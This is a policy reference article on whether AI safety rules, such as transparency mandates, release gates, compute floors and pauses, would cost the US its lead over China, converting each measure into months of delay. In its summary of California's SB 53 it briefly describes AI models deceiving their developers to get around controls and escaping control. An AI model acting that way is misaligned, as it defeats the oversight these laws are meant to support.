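# Which AI Safety Measures Slow a Country's AI Progress, and by How Much

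## What the China argument claims and what counts as slowing down

The China argument holds that restraining AI development in the United States would mainly give China an advantage. It comes up in debates over almost every proposed rule for AI companies, from a duty to report accidents to a halt in training. Politicians of both American parties, lobbyists and some AI executives have used it. American companies build the most capable AI systems, known as the frontier, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai follow some months behind. This gap is the American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes a short version of the argument from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts."

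Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The measure slows AI progress in the United States.
2. China does not slow down with it.
3. The time lost is large relative to the lead.
4. The lead matters.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a rule adds paperwork but doesn't delay a developer, the first premise is false for that rule. A two-week delay would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, which is a loss but hardly enough to put China ahead. This reference tests the first three premises for one measure at a time and assumes the fourth.

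People who make the argument disagree about how much the size of the loss matters. For Sacks, any lost month is serious. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. On his view, a rule that delays the US by one month is acceptable if the lead is at least that long. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and found nobody with a clear answer. Much of this thinking rests on an intuition that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes and then disputes: if the US slows, China will carry on at roughly its present rate until it takes the lead.

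Some critics dispute the premise that the lead matters. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the supposed race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older essay, argues that a few months' lead is decisive only if AI improves itself so fast that those months put the leader whole technologies ahead. Otherwise the laggard simply has slightly worse AI, much as a country without the latest stealth bomber has slightly worse planes. But one can want the lead without believing in a finish line, and Arbel and Tokson themselves grant that American superiority can be beneficial at the margin. Granting the premise also makes little difference here, because if the lead did not matter, the China argument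 would fail no matter how much the measures slowed AI progress.

### Five kinds of measure

A transparency or incident-reporting mandate requires developers to disclose how they build and test their systems, or what has gone wrong with them. Arbel and Tokson recount that President Biden's executive order required basic safety reporting of this kind until President Trump rescinded it in one of his first acts in office.

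Pre-deployment testing checks a system for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. Testing alone does not stop a release, but a release gate bars the developer from releasing a system until someone has approved it or a waiting period has ended. The White House set up something close to a gate after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the result as preapproval in practice.

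Liability rules make developers pay for harm that their systems cause. The rules apply after the harm occurs, but the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take care beforehand. The standard example is product liability, which makes manufacturers responsible for defective goods. The podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether product liability could work for AI.

Limits on computing power, or compute, vary in strength. A compute threshold places legal duties on training runs above a stated size but still allows them. A compute cap forbids such runs or the hardware for them. A compute floor reserves a minimum share of a company's compute for a stated use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes two floors together, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That would leave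 about 5% for making models more capable.

A pause halts training, or other work that makes frontier systems more capable, for a stated time or until developers meet some condition. AI Futures Project proposes a pause as a stopgap and suggests that a simple way to enforce it is to require companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

### How developers make a frontier system

Building a frontier system requires compute, algorithms and data. The compute comes from large clusters of specialised chips, and each step up in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the last. Algorithms are the methods for training and running the model, and better ones get more capability out of the same chips. The data used to be mostly text from the internet, but developers now also need practice tasks, such as programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

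Developers usually begin a new model with pre-training, in which the model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The developer sets a goal, such as solving a hard math problem, lets the model experiment, and strengthens whatever led to success. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning. It also describes a cheaper method for followers called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger,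 model.

The developer then tests the finished model and may release it. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers send requests over the internet and don't get a copy of the model. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the model's internal numbers and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

However, a developer can use a new model inside the company weeks or months before releasing it. One of the main things the model can do there is AI research, including writing the code for its own successor. The pace of progress can therefore depend more on when a model becomes useful to its makers than on when the public gets it.

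### Four things a measure can slow

"Slowing AI" can mean delaying the best system inside a laboratory, delaying the best system that the public can use, reducing the lead over China, or slowing the adoption of AI across the economy. A measure can do one of these without doing the others.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March and would release it that day, but a release gate holds it back until 1 June. The developer's researchers still have the model from 1 March and start on the next one that day, with the same chips and staff they would have had without the gate. The gate therefore delays the release by three months without delaying the capability. If every later model also waits three months, the public stays three months behind where it would have been, but doesn't fall further behind with each model.

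ChinaTalk makes the same distinction. It considers a scenario in which American laboratories keep building but hold new models for longer safety tests. It does not count this as pacing, the current word for deliberately slowing the frontier, because capabilities grow as fast as before. The example assumes that the developer can do without three months of sales and customer feedback. A company would also lose some capability if it needed that revenue to buy its next chips, or if it had to take researchers off the next model to run the tests.

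Conversely, a measure can slow progress inside the laboratory without delaying public release. One option from AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, but they could still sell their newest model at once. The public would then have that model months before the company's own researchers could use it for research.

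The lead is harder to reason about because it is the difference between two countries' progress. An American delay shortens the lead only to the extent that it doesn't also delay China, and it may delay China a good deal, since Chinese developers learn from American models. The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. Under the three-month gate, a comparison of released models would show China gaining up to three months on the US even if nothing had changed inside either country's labs.

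Adoption depends on price, trust, regulation in each industry and the habits of firms, so it can speed up or slow down independently of the frontier. A strict liability rule for medical AI might keep systems out of hospitals for years without slowing the frontier. The 70% floor might even help adoption, because it would shift compute from research to customers. Qian complains that people in the American debate confuse adoption with frontier progress and treat China's electricity supply, its engineers and the popularity of its open-weight models as signs that it is about to win at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she argues that its AI developers are limited by their supply of advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace.

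### How large the lead is

The most widely used estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

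For example, at the end of that period, in December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best American score was last at or below that level just before mid-April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored nearly 147. The gap was therefore about eight months. Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops at once, so a measurement taken just after a strong Chinese release will show a short lead. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and had slipped to ninth by mid-September.

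AI Futures Project judges, without a direct measurement, that the US lead over China is about four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped altogether. The UK AI Security Institute gives a similar range of four to seven months, but it covers only cyber tasks and two Chinese open-weight models. Cyber results can also differ between tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. That result is also uncertain, because CAISI based its estimate of the model's cyber ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

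On broader tests, the American government's figures are close to Epoch's average or slightly above it. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks. It describes two of them as held out and uncontaminated, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. It found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. Z.ai had compared the same model's coding with that of later American models. Both claims could be true, because a model can be strong at coding and weaker elsewhere. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the next model in the series is probably narrower than its best American rivals, and notes that many companies, including American ones, buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. Estimates that rely heavily on popular coding tests will therefore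 tend to understate the lead.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they miss unreleased frontier models. A ChinaTalk writer would add about two months to Epoch's seven to correct for this, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are a personal estimate, but adding some time seems right.

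Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same number from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for Chinese open-weight models in particular. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the lead may well have shrunk in early 2026. But Epoch's seven-month and four-month averages come from different comparisons, so the difference between them does not by itself measure how much China has gained.

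Percentages are even less useful. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in Chinese models' performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed the best American model at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model at 47, a shortfall of 28%. China did not fall that far behind in a few weeks; the tests differ, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its own. Converting a gap in points into months also requires knowing how fast the leaders are gaining points.

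The same November article gives the most recent estimates of the gap in months. It cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also suggests that the gap could reach nine months, because the US has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers have made distillation harder. That projection depends on both measures remaining effective.

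Some writers doubt that one number can describe the gap between American and Chinese AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, observes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that China may be ahead for a user who must run a model on private hardware without the developer's permission. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) would rather ask what the gap would become if the US slowed down. That question is better for policy, but answering it requires an estimate of today's gap. Seven months is a fair central figure for released models, and four to nine covers most current estimates. A one-month delay that affected only the US would use up between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead.

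## How to turn the cost of a measure into months of delay

An evaluation team takes money, a waiting period takes days, and a rule on computing power takes a share of a company's chips. The American lead is measured in months, so anyone comparing these measures with the lead has to convert each of them into months of delay.

The time lost also depends on whether a measure causes a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown. After a one-off delay of ten days, a developer stays ten days behind where it would have been. A lasting slowdown lowers the rate of progress, so the loss grows for as long as the slowdown lasts. A developer that progresses at 90% of its former rate makes 10.8 months of progress in a year, a loss of 1.2 months. After three years it has lost 3.6 months, and if only the US slowed down, it would lose a seven-month lead in a little under six years.

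### Lost compute

Suppose a measure takes a constant fraction of the compute that a developer would otherwise use for training. Training compute grows fast, so the developer still reaches any given amount, only later. If compute grows g-fold a year and the measure takes a fraction f, the developer has 1 − f times the compute it would have had. It makes up the shortfall once growth has multiplied its compute by 1/(1 − f), which takes

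delay in years = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% loss at fivefold growth, −ln(0.9) is 0.105 and ln(5) is 1.609, so the delay is 0.065 years, or 24 days.

| Share of training compute lost | Delay if compute grows 3x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 2% | 7 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 35 days | 28 days | 24 days |
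| 50% | 7.6 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |

The delay doesn't grow from one model to the next, because the measure always takes the same fraction of compute. With a 10% loss, every model is 24 days late. Delays from separate measures do add up. If one measure takes 10% of compute and a second takes 10% of what remains, together they delay each model by 48 days.

Fivefold growth is a round figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, cites research which found that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year. His companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), notes that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It treats this as a fast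 case because Anthropic was growing faster than most and spending isn't the same as physical compute. As the table shows, when growth is slower, each lost percent causes a longer delay.

The formula leaves out improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms tripled what developers could get from a chip each year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and losing 10% of compute would cause a delay of 14 days instead of 24. But developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the measure reduces that compute too, the delay would be longer than 14 days, possibly as long as 24.

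A measure that slows the growth of compute is more serious than one that causes a one-off delay, because the developer falls further behind each year. Suppose a rule frightens investors, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. After one year the developer has a tenth less compute than it would have had and is 24 days behind. After two years it is 48 days behind.

Treating each dollar of compliance as a dollar less for training is also a pessimistic assumption, at least in the short run. Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, according to the registration statement that Gan cites. A new bill for lawyers or evaluators wouldn't stop the company from using chips it has already booked. It might mean fewer chips in later years, or the money might come out of profits or some other budget.

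### Calendar holds

Some measures impose a wait directly, such as a 30-day review or a 60-day waiting period. The wait delays a project only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, and only by the days that don't overlap with other necessary work.

How long a government test delays a model's release depends on when the test can start and what the developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and needs five weeks to prepare it for sale. A six-week test that starts on 1 March delays the release by one week. If the testers insist on testing the version customers will get, and so can't start until the preparation is over, the same test delays the release by six weeks. If the developer would have spent four weeks on similar tests of its own after the preparation, and the government's test replaces them, the delay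 is two weeks.

An estimate of delay also has to specify which date is delayed. The release gate in the previous section postponed the public's access to a model without delaying the laboratory's own progress. The critical path for that progress includes whatever the next model needs: chips, researchers' time and, increasingly, the newest existing model as a research assistant. A hold on internal deployment or on the start of training is on that path, so it delays the laboratory's progress.

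The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a hold needn't delay the company's research by as much as it delays the model, because the chips can run other experiments in the meantime.

Holds that recur with every model are harder to convert into months of delay. Suppose a developer takes 24 weeks to go from one model to the next, and a new rule adds a two-week wait before each training run. If each model depends on the one before it, the developer now completes two cycles a year, including four weeks of waiting, and falls four weeks further behind every year. If the supply of chips sets the pace, the delayed run can use more chips than it could have used on time, and the developer stays about two weeks behind however many models it trains.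 Real laboratories are presumably somewhere in between, and move closer to losing four weeks a year as models do more of the research on their successors.

Delays of the same length can also postpone different amounts of capability. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research over 18 months, and the frontier covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three. A one-month hold during those last three months would postpone far more capability than a one-month hold at the start. Either hold would take one month off the lead, but someone who expects AI to improve itself this fast has a reason to care more about late delays than early ones.

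### Research compute

The lost-compute formula treats capability as a matter of how large a training run a developer can afford. Much of a laboratory's compute goes to research instead: trying out methods, most of which never reach a finished model. A developer with half as much compute for research will drop its least promising experiments first, so it should lose less than half its speed. Gan's model expresses this in one equation:

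speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the laboratory's compute, and x is the share used for capability research, so x × K is its research compute. F is the capability of its best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with help from a model of that capability. The exponent ε determines how strongly research speed responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, which makes speed proportional to the square root of research compute. Quadrupling research compute then doubles the speed, halving it reduces the speed by about 29%, and losing 10% of it reduces the speed by about 5%.

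The scenario starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of all compute going to capability research. Suppose a rule halves that share. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan works out the delay as follows:

1. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12 months.
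2. Over 18 months, the full-speed laboratory accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research capacity, which is what it needs to finish.
3. The slowed laboratory accumulates capacity at 71% of that rate, so it has to continue until 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59.
4. It gets there in month 22.1, which is 4.1 months late.

Without growth in compute, every milestone would take √2 times as long, and the last would be 7.5 months late. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed laboratory reaches each later stage when chips are more plentiful. If the equation is run over a longer period, the delay from halving research compute rises towards six months, the figure in the table above for a 50% loss at fourfold growth, but never passes it. The exponent does not affect this limit, because a low exponent makes lost compute matter less but also means that new compute makes up for the loss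 more slowly. The lost-compute formula therefore gives an upper limit for Gan's delay, provided that compute keeps growing at the same rate and the lost share stays constant.

For smaller losses, Gan calculates that each percentage point of total compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. He assumes that customers have given up some of their compute to safety research first. The delay falls to 0.08 months if the exponent is 0.3 and to 0.09 months if the research share is 65%. It ranges from 0.07 to 0.15 months, or about two to five days, if the full-speed period lasts from nine to 36 months.

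However, the scenario rests on judgments rather than measured parameters. The 18 months and the probabilities of catastrophe that Gan uses elsewhere in the model come from AI Futures Project. Gan chose the exponent of one half, the six-month doubling time and the starting shares himself as illustrative values, and he says his numbers "are not estimates." The research share is the easiest to check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. That is about 66%, well above Gan's 50%, though it includes internal uses other than research. Nobody has a comparable figure for the exponent.

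In the model, the delay also depends on whose compute a measure takes. If a laboratory moves chips from serving customers to safety research, customers get less service, but capability research keeps its share and every milestone arrives on its original date. The same distinction matters for compute floors. Gan holds the growth of compute fixed, so the model leaves out the chips a company might not buy later because it sold less.

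### Scott Alexander's estimate

The best-known attempt to estimate the cost of safety rules is *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2025. It considers the duties in bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: disclosing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, testing for catastrophic capabilities and reporting the results.

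He first estimates the cost of the tests. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar work on publicly available models, and he estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes $25 million for a laboratory that does the work itself, because large companies pay higher salaries. He then guesses that training GPT-6 will cost $25–75 billion. If it costs $25 billion, testing would add 0.1%.

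Alexander asked people who work at AI laboratories whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for third-party audits and chips that report their location, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next, bringing the total to 1–2%. By his count the US has ten times as much compute as China. If that would let it train a model ten times larger than China's best, the rules would reduce this to about 9.8 times.

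He doesn't convert this into time, but he equates a tenfold compute advantage with a time advantage of one to two years, which makes the conversion possible. A fall from 10 to 9.8 removes ln(10/9.8)/ln(10), or 0.9%, of the time advantage. This is about three days if tenfold is worth one year and about six days if it is worth two. The table above gives five days for a 2% loss at fivefold growth, which is within this range. Three to six days is between 1.5% and 3% of a seven-month lead.

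The weakest number in the estimate is the cost of a training run. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure in 2025 at $7.33 billion, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Alexander's figure of $25 billion for a training run is therefore much too high for at least one leading developer. As a share of Anthropic's bill, $25 million is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, or 3.4% with the tenfold allowance. At fivefold growth, 3.4% is a delay of about eight days, and doubling it to cover the later round of demands gives about 16 days. Correcting the training cost therefore raises the estimated delay from days to a couple of weeks at most.

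The tenfold allowance is a bigger problem, because it combines staff spending with delay. Staff spending can reasonably appear as a percentage of a budget, but delay can't. A two-week hold on the critical path delays the project by two weeks whether the training run costs $1 billion or $75 billion, so multiplying an evaluator's salary can't measure it. A reader can't tell how many days of waiting Alexander's informants assumed when they suggested the figure, or whether they were thinking of any particular law.

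Alexander considers the possibility that he is off by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such rules. By his equation, one rule that took 10% of training compute would cause a delay of 17 to 33 days. Ten of them, each taking a tenth of what the others left, would cut the compute advantage from 10 to about 3.5 and cause a delay of five and a half to 11 months. That could exceed the whole lead, and he agrees that delays on this scale could decide a close race. But he argues that other policies, above all export controls on chips, would still matter far more. He also limits his claim to rules on the companies that train frontier models. Laws that burden the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI may slow adoption in ways he says are hard to express as lost compute.

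### Rohit Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan answered Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's premises, including that safety rules might help American competitiveness, but disagrees with how Alexander calculates their cost. He thinks a budget line captures the cost of safety work only if the evaluators work separately from everyone else, and that no organisation works like that. Researchers wait for approvals, attend meetings and avoid projects that would need a review. He argues that this "coordination friction" slows the whole organisation, including people who don't work on compliance.

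Krishnan's example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He says the strain they put on the business is far greater than their 2.5% share of the staff, though he grants that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also suspects that the young researchers whom laboratories compete to hire would rather not work under more compliance rules. He expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 2001.

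If Krishnan is right that safety measures slow work through friction, the size of Alexander's budget line hardly matters. A lasting slowdown of 10% delays progress by 1.2 months a year, or 36 days. In the first year alone, that is six to 12 times the three to six days Alexander's estimate implies, and the delay keeps growing. Even a lasting slowdown of 1% would exceed his total within two years. Showing that a measure causes little delay therefore requires evidence that friction is small, which a list of salaries can't provide.

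But the 10% is only an illustration, and Krishnan offers no measurement. Facebook's legal department would slow the company by 10% only if each member held up as much work as four employees do. This is possible, but Facebook's lawyers deal with privacy, competition, advertising and speech for products with billions of users in many countries, while the rules that Alexander discusses concern a few models a year at each company. The likely slowdown depends on how often a measure interrupts ordinary research, which varies enormously among the measures in this debate. Requiring tests of finished models might occupy a few dozen specialists and leave most researchers alone, but requiring approval for each experiment would interrupt everyone.

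Friction also may not accumulate as the figure of 1.2 months a year assumes. Suppose compliance makes research 10% slower with the same chips and models, which multiplies the speed in Gan's equation by 0.9. A milestone due after 18 months then arrives 1.2 months late, and the total delay never exceeds 1.8 months while compute keeps doubling every six months. The laboratory is always less productive than it would have been, but growing compute limits how far it falls behind. Without that growth, the same milestone would be two months late, and the delay would keep increasing for later milestones.

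On these assumptions, constant friction isn't enough to support the worst version of Krishnan's argument. Friction could increase, as he predicts when he says that rules accumulate. Compliance could reduce the growth of the inputs, for example by driving away talent or investors. Or people could become the bottleneck, so that more chips no longer make up for slower approvals. These worries are reasonable, but they concern the future more than the rules now proposed. Krishnan himself writes that most current proposals don't yet seem to have such an effect.

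### What could measure friction

A laboratory could measure much of this from its own records. It could compare three things before and after a rule took effect: the time from proposing an experiment to getting the result, the hours researchers spent on compliance, and the hours chips sat idle while someone waited for approval. Other things change at the same time, so it would be more reliable to introduce a new procedure in some teams a few months before others and compare the teams. Outsiders could compare the intervals between model releases at companies that a law covers and companies that it doesn't, but there are few frontier developers and their schedules vary for many reasons.

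No published study of this kind seems to exist for AI developers. The closest thing to an estimate of friction is Alexander's tenfold allowance, which is an informal opinion from an unstated number of informants. On recruitment, a reader who knows many AI researchers replied to Krishnan that most of them want companies to build advanced AI carefully and responsibly, and that many had moved to Anthropic. This is an anecdote, but the evidence for Krishnan's suspicion is so far no better.

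According to Gan, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If all of that compute would otherwise have gone to training more capable models, the lost-compute formula gives a one-time delay of about two weeks. But the estimate relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could, and it leaves out researchers' time. Anthropic also did this work without a law setting the amount, so a law requiring the same work would divert no more compute, although it might add paperwork.

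The company also says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. Together with the postponed training run, this shows that safety work can delay a leading laboratory. Estimating friction from these delays would require knowing how long each lasted, what else was happening at the time, and how much of the delay a legal duty would have added. Anthropic's accounts are not designed to provide this information, because the company plans and assesses its compute as a whole and not by individual workload.

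In the meantime, one can work backwards from a delay to the slowdown that would cause it. To delay a developer by one month over two years, compliance would have to slow progress by about 4% on average, or roughly one working day in every 24. A critic of a particular rule should be able to name the approvals, meetings or waiting times that would add up to that much delay.

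## Transparency and incident-reporting mandates

Transparency laws are easy to examine this way because each one specifies which documents a developer must produce and when. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The European Union imposes similar duties on developers of what it calls general-purpose models.

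The state laws cover nearly the same companies. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above the compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is presumably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret, but very few companies have these duties.

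### What developers must do

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), centres on a safety framework that large developers must publish. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and handles the risks of internal deployment. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaped control. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year.

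When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment.

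Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm. These are a catastrophe, a death or injury from loss of control, and a death or injury from model theft or tampering. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report is short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether internal deployment was involved.

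SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel for such reports, with monthly updates on any investigation.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, make plain. The main differences concern timing, audits and penalties:

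| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Before training | Nothing | File company details | File company details |
| Before or at release | Publish report | Publish report | Publish report |
| After a safety incident | 15 days to report | 72 hours to report | 72 hours to report |
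| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The auditor writes a report that describes any material failures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

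The EU's rules also cover models trained with less computing power. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. The EU's list of risks is also longer, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers.

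### What a developer must finish before training or release

SB 53 does not require a developer to complete anything before starting a training run. Its framework is a standing document, so an established company already has one when it begins work on its next model.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company doesn't have to wait for approval after filing it. The company renews the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or when the details change. Operating without one in Illinois can cost $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A well-run company should be able to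 handle this paperwork without delaying its models.

The release report could delay a model's release more directly, but only if the report is unfinished when the model is ready. All three states require developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. Developers already describe new models and their test results in documents called system cards, and a system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. Giving the model to outside evaluators does not count as a release, so testing can begin before the report is written.

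European duties could take longer to meet, particularly if a signatory of the Code has to find outside evaluators and give them time to work. But a developer can launch in the United States first and in Europe later, in which case the delay affects European customers without slowing the developer's own progress.

The laws could still cause a longer wait through the framework. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. However, the framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Suppose a company commits in its framework to completing a two-week assessment before extensive internal deployment. Breaking that commitment would violate state law, even though the company chose the two weeks itself. Like any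 hold on internal deployment, the assessment can delay the company's own progress.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to do far more before training a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely, all before initial training began. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's original bill prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act drops this prohibition. Claims that "AI safety laws" cause delay are therefore ambiguous unless they specify the version.

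### How many hours compliance takes

The closest official estimate of the burden is for a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden's executive order. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

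In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. He argues that this is too low, citing three trade associations that made the same complaint to the bureau and a review by the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, that found large errors in official estimates of paperwork. One estimate had understated the burden by as much as $270 million, but another had overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went both ways, the review is better evidence that official estimates are unreliable than that this one is too low.

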